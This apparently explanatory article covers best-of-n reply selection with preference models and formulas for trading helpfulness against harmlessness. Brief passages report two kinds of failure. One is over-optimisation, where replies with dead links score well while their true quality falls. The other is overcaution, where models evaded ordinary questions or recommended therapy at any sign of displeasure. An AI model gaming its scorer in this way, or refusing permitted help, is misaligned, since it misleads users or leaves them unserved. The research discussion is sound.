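# Choosing one chatbot reply from several by human-preference scores: helpfulness, harmlessness and diversity

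## How a chatbot picks one reply from several

In best-of-n selection, a chatbot's language model drafts n replies to the same message, a second model scores each draft, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The second model learned to score replies from people's choices between pairs of them. This method leaves the language model unchanged, but it takes more computing because the system writes n replies to deliver one.

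The drafts are called candidates, and the model that writes them is the base model. Most papers call the scoring model a reward model, but "preference model" is plainer, since the preference score it gives a reply is an estimate of what people would prefer. The whole procedure is also called rejection sampling, reranking or sample-and-rank.

### Why one message gets many replies

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a raw number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random according to them. Each token depends on the ones before it, so two runs on the same message can differ from the first word and produce quite different replies.

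A setting called temperature, T, controls how often the draw departs from the likeliest token. If token i has logit z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose only three tokens are possible, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The likeliest token rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 51% at 2. Near zero, the model picks the likeliest token every time, so all the candidate replies are identical and there is nothing to choose between. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) observed in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* that high temperatures bring in rarer and more specific words, such as names, but can also give too much probability to wrong tokens.

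That paper introduced Meena, a Google chatbot, and printed ten of its sampled replies to the question "Why do you like the ocean?" One was written as if by a marine biology student who had moved to Hawaii and loved snorkelling. Another called the ocean pretty and soothing. The researchers also tried beam search, which keeps the most probable partial sentences at each step, without random sampling. Seven of its ten replies were versions of one joke, that the speaker doesn't like the ocean but loves it, and the other three asked why the user didn't like the ocean.

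The ocean question has no single correct answer, and neither do many of the queries people send to chatbots. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort real queries sent to GPT-4, and found 26,070 that allow many good answers and 8,817 that do not. These were short, single messages in English, so the three-to-one ratio may not hold for chatbot use in general. When 25 people judged the same pair of replies to an open-ended query, they often disagreed about which was better.

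Candidate replies may be similar even when a message has many good answers. Jiang and colleagues found that one model's replies to the same open-ended query tend to resemble each other closely. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) respond that much of this resemblance comes from answering the same prompt, though they also found some that this doesn't explain.

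### How a preference model learns to score

The model that scores replies is trained on comparisons. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons at the AI company OpenAI. Each consisted of a Reddit post, two summaries of it, and a paid labeller's choice between them. The researchers took a language model that could already summarise, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained the modified model to predict the labellers' choices. For a chatbot, each comparison uses a conversation instead of a post and two replies instead of two summaries.

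A formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score B − score A))

Say reply A scores 1.5 and reply B scores 0.5. Then exp(0.5 − 1.5) is about 0.37, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / 1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a three-point gap gives the higher-scoring reply 95%. During training, the penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. If the rater chose B, training adjusts the model more strongly, raising B's score relative to A's.

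The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the field for statisticians, conclude that comparisons can reveal only relative scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. A score of 1.5 is therefore neither good nor bad in itself, and since raters compare replies to the same message, there is little reason to compare scores across different messages. Best-of-n only ranks candidate replies for one conversation, so it doesn't need absolute scores or comparisons across messages.

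*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, compared preference models' predicted percentages with raters' actual choices. The predictions matched very well for a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, while a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident. Both results concern replies similar to the training data, but choosing the top-scoring reply favors unusually high scores. Theorists therefore distinguish a reply's true quality, which nobody can observe, from the learned score that stands in for it, as *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) does.

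### The best-of-n rule

The guidance that Bai and colleagues wrote for their raters includes a user who has just got a dog, already has a cat, and wants to know how to introduce them. With n = 4, selection would go like this:

1. The base model drafts four complete replies, each independently of the others.
2. The preference model reads the conversation together with each candidate and returns a score for each.
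3. The system finds the highest score.
4. The user sees that candidate, and the system discards the other three. The next message starts the process again.

The candidates below follow sample replies in the same guidance. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Candidate | Content | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Calls the pets cute and asks for a fuller description | 0.2 |
| B | Links to a website with advice, but the site does not exist | 1.1 |
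| C | Cites a made-up statistic and advises feeding the animals side by side | 0.7 |
| D | Advises a slow, controlled introduction and a separate retreat for each animal | 1.9 |

The rule shows D. By the formula above, about 69% of raters would prefer D to B. If the system had drafted only A and B, the user would have got the dead link. A larger n helps because it makes it more likely that one of the drafts is good, but it doesn't make the preference model better at identifying that draft. If the raters had liked confident-looking links and B had scored 2.3, the rule would have shown B, and drafting more candidates would have produced more replies like B. Researchers use the term over-optimisation for selecting so hard on an imperfect score that the score rises while true quality falls. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) documents this pattern on school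 mathematics problems.

Given a conversation x and candidate replies y_1 to y_n, the system shows the y_i with the highest preference score r(x, y_i). When n = 1, this is ordinary sampling. For any n, the system can only show a reply that the base model has generated.

Choosing from several replies also delays the response. Chatbots usually display a reply word by word as they write it, but this system cannot show one until it has written and scored every candidate. Bai and colleagues' raters therefore had to wait for the whole reply. When the researchers compared a best-of-n system with an ordinary one, they held back the ordinary reply too, so that speed would not influence the raters' judgement. The slower conversations took more of the raters' time, and the researchers raised their pay.

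Developers can also use a preference model to train the base model. One method is to gather the winning candidates and train the base model on them, so that it learns to write such replies in a single draft. *BrowserAgent* (2025), a study of models that operate a web browser, calls this rejection sampling fine-tuning, which is easy to confuse with best-of-n because "rejection sampling" is also a common name for best-of-n. Another method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the base model step by step towards higher preference scores. Selecting a reply when serving the model leaves the model unchanged, and developers can add it to a model that has already had either kind of training.

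Some systems use the same scorers to choose replies and to filter training data. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google chatbot that dropped candidates with low safety scores and ranked the rest for quality during conversations. The team also used these scorers to filter 2.5 million turns of dialogue down to 800,000, and trained the model on what remained. A gain measured on the finished system therefore cannot be attributed to selection alone.

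### From sample-and-rank to assistants

Early neural chatbots were known for bland replies, and one remedy was to generate several and choose among them. Meena generated 20 candidates at a temperature of 0.88 and showed the one the model gave the highest probability, with no human judgement involved. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), published three months later, compared this sample-and-rank method with beam search and other ways of generating a reply. LaMDA at first used a similar method, scoring 16 candidates by the model's own probability and the reply's length. After fine-tuning, it ranked candidates by how it predicted crowdworkers would rate them.

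Selection by human preference developed in summarisation. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to compare scoring methods, and found that summaries chosen by their preference models were better than those chosen by ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference text. *WebGPT* (2021) applied best-of-n to answers written with the help of a web browser, choosing from 4, 16 or 64 candidates. The method reached general assistants in 2022, when Bai and colleagues had raters hold open conversations with a best-of-n system, usually with 16 candidates, partly to collect comparisons between better replies. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues wrote that the method was generally not used in practice because of the computing it requires for every reply. By October 2026, *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for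 inference-time alignment* described it as widely used.

### Three meanings of diversity

Suppose a user asks for a name for a cat, and the four candidates suggest Miso, Luna, Pixel and Biscuit. Candidate diversity, the difference among the drafts for one message, is high. Now suppose the preference model always gives Luna the top score, and the base model suggests Luna in 30% of its drafts. The chance that Luna appears among four drafts is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, and among 16 drafts it is over 99%. A best-of-16 chatbot will therefore suggest Luna to nearly everyone who asks. Repeat diversity, the difference among the replies shown when the same message arrives many times or from many users, is then very low, even though the drafts are as varied as before.

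Corpus diversity is the variety of wording across replies to many different messages. Opening every reply with the same sentence reduces corpus diversity, even when the replies cover different topics.

Kirk and colleagues define measures of repeat and corpus diversity, which they call per-input and across-input diversity. For per-input diversity, they take 16 outputs for each of 500 messages, compute the variety within each set of 16, and average the results. For across-input diversity, they take one output per message and compute the variety of the pooled 500. Under ordinary sampling, candidate and repeat diversity are the same, since every draft is a reply that someone might see. They differ under best-of-n, where repeat diversity also takes more computation to measure, because 16 shown replies from a best-of-16 chatbot require 256 drafts.

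### What raters meant by helpful and harmless

Bai and colleagues deliberately left "helpful" and "harmful" for their raters to interpret, so in practice each word is defined by the task the raters performed. In one task, raters asked a model for help with any text-based task, saw two replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as abusive language or help planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply, so the harmlessness data counts the reply they didn't choose as the better one.

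Helpfulness and harmlessness were not completely separate even here. The guidance for the helpfulness task asked for the sort of help a friend or an expert would give, but it also told raters that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. People also interpreted the terms differently. The Anthropic researchers agreed with their raters on only about 63% of comparisons, whereas labellers and researchers in the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues agreed on 77%.

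Raters judge helpfulness while reading a reply, but the reply is useful if acting on it afterwards gets the user closer to what they wanted. Bai and colleagues told raters that lying isn't helpful, but found that the raters often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. A preference model trained on such choices will learn to give high scores to replies with dead links. Thoppilan and colleagues set a stricter test for LaMDA in specific roles such as teaching. They counted a reply as helpful only if the user had independently looked up the information, found it correct and considered the reply helpful.

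Engagement, meaning how much and how long people keep talking to a chatbot, is also a separate measure, because someone who gets the right answer may close the window at once. Adiwardana and colleagues compared Meena with XiaoIce, a Mandarin-speaking chatbot that they describe as optimised for long-term engagement. Volunteers found empathy and personality in XiaoIce's replies, but crowdworkers judged only 45% of them to make sense in context and 17% to be specific to the conversation. The paper acknowledges that the comparison was somewhat unfair to XiaoIce, partly because many volunteers shared one account.

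A reply can get a good harmlessness rating by doing very little. A reply that stays harmless by refusing or deflecting is an evasion. Sometimes that is the right reply, as with the bank robbery, but sometimes it leaves an ordinary question unanswered. Adiwardana and colleagues found a similar problem when replies were rated only on whether they made sense. They built a trivial program, GenericBot, that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers judged 70% of its replies sensible, a higher share than for the neural chatbot DialoGPT, but judged none of them specific.

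## Ways of weighing helpfulness against harmlessness

Best-of-n requires a single score for each candidate, but developers usually want at least two things from a reply, that it helps the user and does no harm. Someone has to decide how to combine them, and the decision matters most when the candidate that looks most helpful is also the riskiest.

Suppose a user writes that they want to stop taking their antidepressant. Stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms. The base model drafts four candidate replies. One preference model scores each reply's helpfulness, r, and a second model estimates the probability, s, that the reply is safe. All the numbers are invented.

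| Candidate | Content | Helpfulness r | Safety s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blunt instructions to stop | 3.0 | 0.10 |
| B | Explains the risks and advises seeing the prescriber | 2.2 | 0.80 |
| C | General tips | 1.2 | 0.92 |
| D | Refusal | −1.0 | 0.99 |

Every reply except A looks defensible to somebody, and each of those four can win under some published rule or some setting of it.

### One preference model for both

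The simplest approach leaves the weighing to the preference model. Bai and colleagues trained a single model on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so a candidate gets one score and there is no separate r or s. Developers can still shift the balance during training. They can change the share of each kind of comparison in the data, or they can make mistakes on harmlessness comparisons count for more:

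total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

The Anthropic team held the total at 42,000 comparisons and moved the mixture from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10 percentage points. A model trained on only one kind did significantly worse than chance on the other, usually favoring the reply the raters had rejected. The team also raised λ from 1 to 10. This cut accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

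A model trained only on helpfulness comparisons would probably put A first for the antidepressant message, and one trained only on harmlessness comparisons would probably put D first. If a model is trained on both, the developer has to run it to find out which reply it ranks first. Bai and colleagues suggest that such models may learn to tell the two kinds of conversation apart and score each by a different standard. If so, the model contains an unwritten rule for trading help against harm, which nobody can adjust without retraining. Neither rating task had people judge how much extra help would justify a given risk, so the exchange rate is a by-product of the data. The two kinds of comparison can also interfere with each other in one model, which is a reason to score helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

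### A weighted sum

With separate scores, the developer can add them:

score = r + w × s

The weight w is how many helpfulness points a rise in s from 0 to 1 is worth. Each setting below produces a different winner.

| w | A | B | C | D | Reply shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.10 | 3.00 | 2.12 | −0.01 | A |
| 2 | 3.20 | 3.80 | 3.04 | 0.98 | B |
| 10 | 4.00 | 10.20 | 10.40 | 8.90 | C |
| 50 | 8.00 | 42.20 | 47.20 | 48.50 | D |

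The winning reply changes at weights of about 1.1, 8.3 and 31, so B wins over a fairly wide range. But a developer who chose a weight of 1 because it sounded balanced would send the user the blunt instructions.

The effect of a weight also depends on the scales of the scores. Preference models trained on comparisons produce log-odds, whereas s is a probability. If we convert s to log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), the four safety scores become −2.20, 1.39, 2.44 and 4.60. Adding those to r with a weight of 1 gives 0.80, 3.59, 3.64 and 3.60, so C narrowly wins, whereas A won with the same weight before the conversion.

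The sum trades helpfulness against harm at one fixed rate, for every topic and at every level of risk. At w = 2, a drop of 0.1 in s cancels a 0.2-point gain in helpfulness, whether s falls from 0.99 to 0.89 or from 0.20 to 0.10. Another problem arises when the harm score comes from pairwise comparisons, because a gap in scores then measures how reliably people agree on which reply is worse, not how much worse it is. A one-point gap means that about 73% of raters would call one reply more harmful than the other, and people may agree just as reliably that an insult is worse than a greeting as that a lethal dose is worse than an insult.

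Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested a weighted sum in best-of-n, with up to 191 candidates. They trained one small preference model on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and another on its harmlessness comparisons, then tried

score = w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harmlessness

for weights from 0.1 to 0.9. Equal weights worked best for selection, while 0.6 on helpfulness worked best when they used the scores for reinforcement learning. So the best weight for training a model need not be the best one for choosing among its drafts.

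One objection to sums is that strength on one property can make up for weakness on the other. For example, a reply with a 90% chance of beating a reference reply on each property has the same summed log-odds (4.39) as a reply with a 45% chance on one property and a 99% chance on the other. But the first reply has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both properties, while the second has about a 45% chance.

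### Multiplying the scores

Those last two percentages come from multiplying the probabilities, and several systems do just that. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that chose among eight candidates. It drafted four replies from the conversation alone and four more using results from web searches. One preference model scored each candidate, and a second model estimated the probability that the conversation followed each of a list of rules. Sparrow then showed the candidate with the highest value of

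e^R / (e^R + e^R̄) × (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n)^(1/n)

Here R is the preference score, R̄ is the average preference score on validation data, p_i is the probability that the chatbot followed rule i, and n is the number of rules. The first factor is the Bradley–Terry formula again, which gives the predicted chance that a rater would prefer this reply to one with an average score. The second is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities.

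If the average score is 0 and safety is the only rule, the candidates get these products:

- A: 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.10
- B: 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72
- C: 0.77 × 0.92 = 0.71
- D: 0.27 × 0.99 = 0.27

B wins narrowly. A couldn't win by being more helpful, because the first factor never exceeds 1. But the more rules there are, the less the geometric mean penalizes a reply for probably breaking one of them. If there were ten rules, and A had a 10% chance of following one and was certain to follow the other nine, the second factor would be 0.79 and A's total would rise from 0.10 to 0.76, about level with C's. When the Sparrow team trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning, they instead added the preference and rule scores, after rescaling them so that neither dominated.

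For GPT-5's safety training, OpenAI calculated the reward by multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1 (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). A reply that fully complies with the company's content policy gets a safety score of 1, a severe violation gets 0, and borderline cases fall between. A severe violation therefore earns no reward, however helpful it is.

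Their helpfulness score also rewards a refusal that explains itself and offers constructive alternatives, and this definition can affect which reply wins as much as the formula does. If D told the user how to reach a pharmacist or an urgent-care line, and its helpfulness rose from 0.27 to 0.75, its product would be 0.74 and it would beat B.

Wang and colleagues reach a similar rule from a different direction. They define a reply as good on some property if people would prefer it to a reference reply, subtract the reference's score, and add up the logarithms of the resulting probabilities:

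score = ln σ(r − r_ref) + ln σ(h − h_ref)

In this formula, h is the harmlessness score and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds into a probability. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities ranks candidates in the same order as multiplying the probabilities, so best-of-n picks the same reply either way. The derivation requires the helpfulness and harmlessness judgements to be independent for a given message and reply.

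This version has no weights, but the reference replies play the same role, because setting a low reference for one property makes the choice depend on the other. With a helpfulness reference of 0, our example gives B, as above. If we lower the reference to −1, more replies count as helpful enough, and B scores 0.77 while C scores 0.83.

In the best-of-n experiments, Wang and colleagues set the reference scores for helpfulness and harmlessness at the medians for the base model's replies. They then used a larger preference model, which had played no part in the selection, to measure how many of the selected replies were above both medians. The transformed scores produced a larger share of such replies than the best weighted sum. This is some evidence for the rule, but the test measured exactly what the rule was designed to achieve. Someone who would accept slightly below-average safety for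 a much better answer would want a different test.

### A safety filter, then a ranking

LaMDA's developers avoided an exchange rate between safety and quality altogether. Once its safety filter has removed the candidates below a threshold, the system ranks the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Thoppilan and colleagues give sensibleness three times the weight of specificity or interestingness because, they say, this worked well for all their metrics. If a candidate's chance of being sensible falls by 0.1, its chances of being specific and interesting must rise by a total of 0.3 to compensate. They also mention a safety threshold but don't give its value when they set out the rule. None of the three terms measures helpfulness in the sense of getting the user closer to a goal. For instance, crowdworkers were to mark a reply as interesting if it would catch someone's attention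 or arouse curiosity, or if it was witty or unexpected.

The labels behind these predictions also depend on thresholds. Five crowdworkers judged each reply for quality, and at least three had to agree for it to receive a label such as "sensible". For safety, a reply passed only if at least two of three crowdworkers found no violation of each safety objective. LaMDA scores its own drafts, and because it has already processed the conversation and the reply, each rating takes only a few more tokens.

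For the antidepressant message, with r as the ranking score, a filter at 0.5 removes A and shows B. A filter at 0.9 also removes B and shows C. At 0.95 only the refusal is left, and above 0.99 no reply is left, so the developer needs a fallback. Under this rule, a reply below the threshold can't win by being more helpful, and a reply above it gets no credit for being even safer. The rule depends on the safety model placing replies on the correct side of the threshold, which it sometimes fails to do.

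Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, propose a penalty that starts only above a harm threshold. Their training objective is

average helpfulness − λ × max(average harm − d, 0)

where d is the harm allowed. They also developed a best-of-n version, for which 10 candidates were enough in their experiments. To see what such a penalty does to a single choice, let harm be 1 − s and let d be 0.25. Only A exceeds the limit, by 0.65. B overtakes A once λ passes 1.23, and after that B wins at every larger value, even at 50, where the weighted sum chose the refusal. Once a candidate is safe enough, making the penalty harsher gives it no further advantage. Unlike a strict filter, the rule also still has a top-ranked candidate when all of them exceed the limit.

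### Switching between two preference models

Meta trained separate helpfulness and safety models for its Llama 2-Chat assistant, because the tension between the two aims made it hard for one model to do well on both. The company combined them with a switch. For a message g-tagged in advance as likely to draw unsafe replies, the score was the safety score. The safety score also applied to any reply that scored below 0.15 for safety. In every other case the score was the helpfulness score:

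score = safety, if the message has a safety tag or safety < 0.15; otherwise helpfulness

Meta stated this rule for reinforcement learning, where the combined score served as the reward. A developer could also use it to rank candidates, but Meta did not choose the threshold for best-of-n. At a threshold of 0.15, 89% of the replies that the model flagged on Meta's safety test set were unsafe, and it flagged 55% of the unsafe replies. The rule would have scored the other 45% on helpfulness unless the message had a tag.

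If the antidepressant message has a safety tag, only safety counts and the user gets the refusal. If it has no tag, A keeps its safety score of 0.10 because that is below 0.15, while the other replies get their helpfulness scores. Converted to the same 0-to-1 scale, these are 0.90 for B, 0.77 for C and 0.27 for D, so B wins. Whether the user hears about withdrawal therefore depends on the tag, which is decided before anyone has looked at the replies.

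The switch uses safety as the criterion for risky topics and helpfulness for the rest, which a single weight cannot do. But it compares two different quantities in one ranking, since A's 0.10 is a probability of being safe and D's 0.27 is a measure of helpfulness. If D had been curt enough to score 0.08 for helpfulness, A would have ranked above it.

### A calibrated price for harm

Instead of guessing a weight, a developer can state how much harm is acceptable and calculate the weight that keeps to it. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, do this with the score

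score = r − λ × c

where c is a harm score and λ is the price of a unit of harm. In the example, let c = 1 − s. The score becomes r + λ × s − λ, and since every candidate loses the same λ at the end, the ranking is identical to that of the weighted sum. What is new is the way of choosing the weight.

The method starts from a problem that an earlier training method, Safe RLHF, set for itself. The aim is the highest possible average helpfulness, minus a charge for moving far from the base model's usual replies, while the average harm score stays at or below a budget τ:

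maximise E[r] − β × KL, subject to E[c] ≤ τ

E is an average over messages and replies, KL is the KL divergence of the reply distribution from the base model's, and β sets the size of the penalty for diverging. For any fixed λ, the best distribution multiplies the base model's probability for each reply by exp((r − λc) / β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Raising λ shifts probability toward less harmful replies, so the average harm under this distribution falls or stays the same.

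That makes a binary search possible:

1. Draft 20 replies to each of 2,000 calibration messages and score all 40,000 for helpfulness and harm.
2. Try a λ in the middle of the allowed range. Reweight the 40,000 replies by the formula above and compute their average harm.
3. If the average is over budget, discard the lower half of the range. If it is under budget, discard the upper half.
4. Repeat until the range is very narrow. If the average is already within budget at λ = 0, the answer is 0.

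Each trial requires only arithmetic because it reuses the same replies. The researchers repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the calibration set, which took about two minutes. They adopted the 97.5th percentile of the results as a precaution in case real messages differ from the calibration messages. They warn against using fewer candidates in deployment than in calibration. With a smaller n, the selected replies would stray less far from the base model, and the calculated weight would be too aggressive.

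#### Why the budget holds only on average

A limit on average harm can miss rare but severe failures, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose nine messages in ten are small talk, with harm scores of 0.01, and one in ten is the antidepressant question. If the system always answers that question with A, whose harm score is 0.90, the average harm is 0.099. This is within a budget of 0.10, so the search returns λ = 0 and every user who asks about stopping gets the blunt instructions.

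Pandit and colleagues also criticise this kind of method for limiting harm only on average, but they note that their own training objective does the same. They argue that a limit on every possible reply would make training brittle, since the single worst reply would dominate it. A filter at selection time does apply to each reply, but it relies on the score being right each time.

Averaging also requires harm scores to be comparable across messages, while selection does not. Training on pairwise comparisons leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary for each message. This doesn't affect the choice among replies to one message, but it does affect the average across messages, and therefore λ. Chittepu and colleagues trained their harm model on pairwise comparisons, so a budget of −4 has no meaning outside that model.

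Pairwise training can distort the zero point even when the data include labels for safe and unsafe replies. Pandit and colleagues note that k replies to a message provide k labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so five replies provide 5 labels and 10 comparisons. The comparisons can then push a safe reply into the unsafe range because another reply was safer. They also found that the harm model from Safe RLHF reacted to sensitive words. For example, it gave an unsafe rating to a reply that told a novelist that a character would need a lockpick and should call a locksmith. They trained their own harm model only on safe and unsafe labels.

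#### What happened in the tests

Chittepu and colleagues tested their method on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, two language models with about 3 billion parameters each, choosing from 20 candidates. They varied the budget for the Llama model:

| Harm budget τ | Calculated λ | Average harm of replies shown |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
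| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | budget impossible to meet |

Lower scores mean less harm. The replies met every achievable limit on the average harm score, but the penalty on harm had to rise steeply as the limit approached the safest level the base model could reach. No penalty could bring the average down to −5. The same calibration also met its limit on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

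The main comparison used a budget of −4 and a λ of 0.6 for Llama. The researchers generated replies to 1,024 test messages and scored them for helpfulness and harm with separate, larger models. With no penalty, best-of-n produced highly harmful replies. At λ = 2, it became less helpful and only slightly safer. The calibrated penalty gave the best trade-off of any method that left the base model unchanged. It also beat SafeDPO, a training method, on helpfulness and was competitive on harm. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model under the same kind of budget, did better than all the other methods. For Qwen, the budget was 0.8, λ was 2.0, and the test used 256 messages.

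The researchers also asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the Llama replies from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Its ratings also put Safe RLHF first, so this result doesn't depend on one kind of judge. But its ratings of the best-of-n replies barely changed as λ went from 0 to 0.6 to 2.

Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to how the judge used its two scales. Across all the methods and settings, its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate scoring models, so both ratings seem to reflect one overall impression of quality. Raising λ makes replies safer but less helpful. These changes have opposite effects on that impression, so the ratings end up about where they started.

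This is plausible, and it is a good reason not to tune λ against a single general-purpose judge. But the separate models' measurements of the size of the change may still be inaccurate. These models came from the group that released Safe RLHF, whose harm model Pandit and colleagues found oversensitive to keywords. No people rated the replies, so it is unclear whether users would notice the difference between λ = 0 and λ = 0.6.

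### Who sets the weight

The calibrated method requires choosing a harm budget instead of λ. Chittepu and colleagues chose a strict budget for Llama because its base model already had a low average harm score, and a looser one for Qwen because its base model needed it. The budgets therefore reflect what each model could achieve, not a judgement about how much harm users should face.

In the other systems, the weight often results from choices about training data that the people making them would not describe as setting a weight. Meta left out of its safety data any comparison in which the rater had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, reasoning that people would prefer safer replies anyway. This removed the cases in which a rater might have thought some risk worth taking. Bai and colleagues found that some of their early models, trained by reinforcement learning, recommended therapy whenever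 a user expressed any displeasure. They partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training, which gave helpfulness more weight.

Raters can also introduce preferences that the developer never wanted. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, report that some annotators at OpenAI, ranking replies to messages about self-harm, favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped people elsewhere. Their alternative moves the decision from raters to the authors of a written policy. The policy says which requests the chatbot should refuse and in what manner, and a language model checks each reply for simple features, such as whether it apologises or judges the user. The total score is

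score = r + w_1 × f_1 + w_2 × f_2 + …

where r comes from a preference model trained only on helpfulness and each f is the estimated probability that the reply has a certain feature or belongs to a certain class, such as "ideal". The team fitted the weights so that the total ranked synthetic replies in the order the policy required. They used the score for reinforcement learning, but it has the form of a weighted sum and could rank candidates just as well. The policy's authors can change the order and refit the weights without collecting new human ratings.

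None of these arrangements lets the user choose. Someone whose doctor has already agreed a plan for coming off the drug may want more detail than B offers, and someone in crisis may need a reply unlike any of the four. The Sparrow team argued that developers should eventually be able to adjust the trade-off while the chatbot is running. Selection makes this fairly easy when the scores are separate, since changing w, λ or a threshold requires no retraining.

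## What the mathematics says about gain and loss

However a developer combines helpfulness and harmlessness into a score, the system shows the candidate that scores highest. Some consequences of this selection follow from probability alone, provided that the base model drafts each candidate independently and no two candidates tie. They hold whether or not the scores are accurate.

### How often the best candidate beats a single draft

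Suppose the base model drafts n candidates and then one more reply to the same message, which stands in for what a chatbot without selection would have shown. Each of the n + 1 replies is equally likely to have the highest score. The extra reply comes top with probability 1/(n + 1), so the best candidate beats it with probability

n / (n + 1)

The win rate is 0.80 for n = 4 and 0.94 for n = 16. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give this argument in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* and prove that the win rate can never be higher. But these wins are measured by the same score used to choose the reply. If a random-number generator replaced the preference model, best-of-4 would still win 80% of the time by the random scores, but people would prefer its replies only half the time.

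By the same argument, gains shrink as drafts are added. After 16 drafts, a 17th has a 1 in 17 chance of becoming the new best, so about 94% of the time the extra computing doesn't change which reply is chosen. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) therefore treats choosing n as a trade-off between score and computing.

The size of the gain depends on how the scores are distributed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) states that the highest of n normally distributed scores is on average at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, and approaches that limit as n grows. The exact averages for small n are lower. Each row of the table requires four times as many drafts as the row before.

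| n | Win rate over one draft | Average gain in score (standard deviations) | Largest KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 2.34 | 3.17 |

Ties reduce the win rate. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with only two possible replies, each with probability one half. Even if the model drafts many candidates and the better reply is chosen, a fresh draft will be that same reply half the time, so the win rate never exceeds 0.75 when ties count as half a win. Ties also lower the win rate for questions such as "What is the capital of France?", where many drafts are identical. Replies several sentences long are rarely identical, so the formula is nearly exact for them.

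### How far selection moves replies from the base model

The last column of the table measures how much selection changes the chatbot's behaviour. Let u be the share of the base model's drafts that score below a given reply. The user sees that reply only if the other n − 1 candidates all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1), and any of the n drafts could be the one that wins. Selection therefore multiplies the base model's probability for the reply by

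n × u^(n−1)

At n = 4, the very best reply becomes four times as likely and a median reply half as likely. At n = 16, the median reply becomes about 2,000 times rarer. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this multiplier over the replies users see. Among those replies the average of ln u is −1/n, which gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives this formula as an exact value by treating scores as continuous, so that ties never occur. Many earlier papers used it as exact for all language models, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, as *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) also notes. In the two-reply example, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

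Developers watch the divergence from the base model because a model that stays close to its base should keep most of its other abilities. Best-of-n is very efficient by that standard. Gui and colleagues calculated the highest win rate that any reweighting of the base model's replies could achieve at a given divergence. At the divergence of best-of-4, that maximum is about 0.804, and best-of-4 achieves 0.800.

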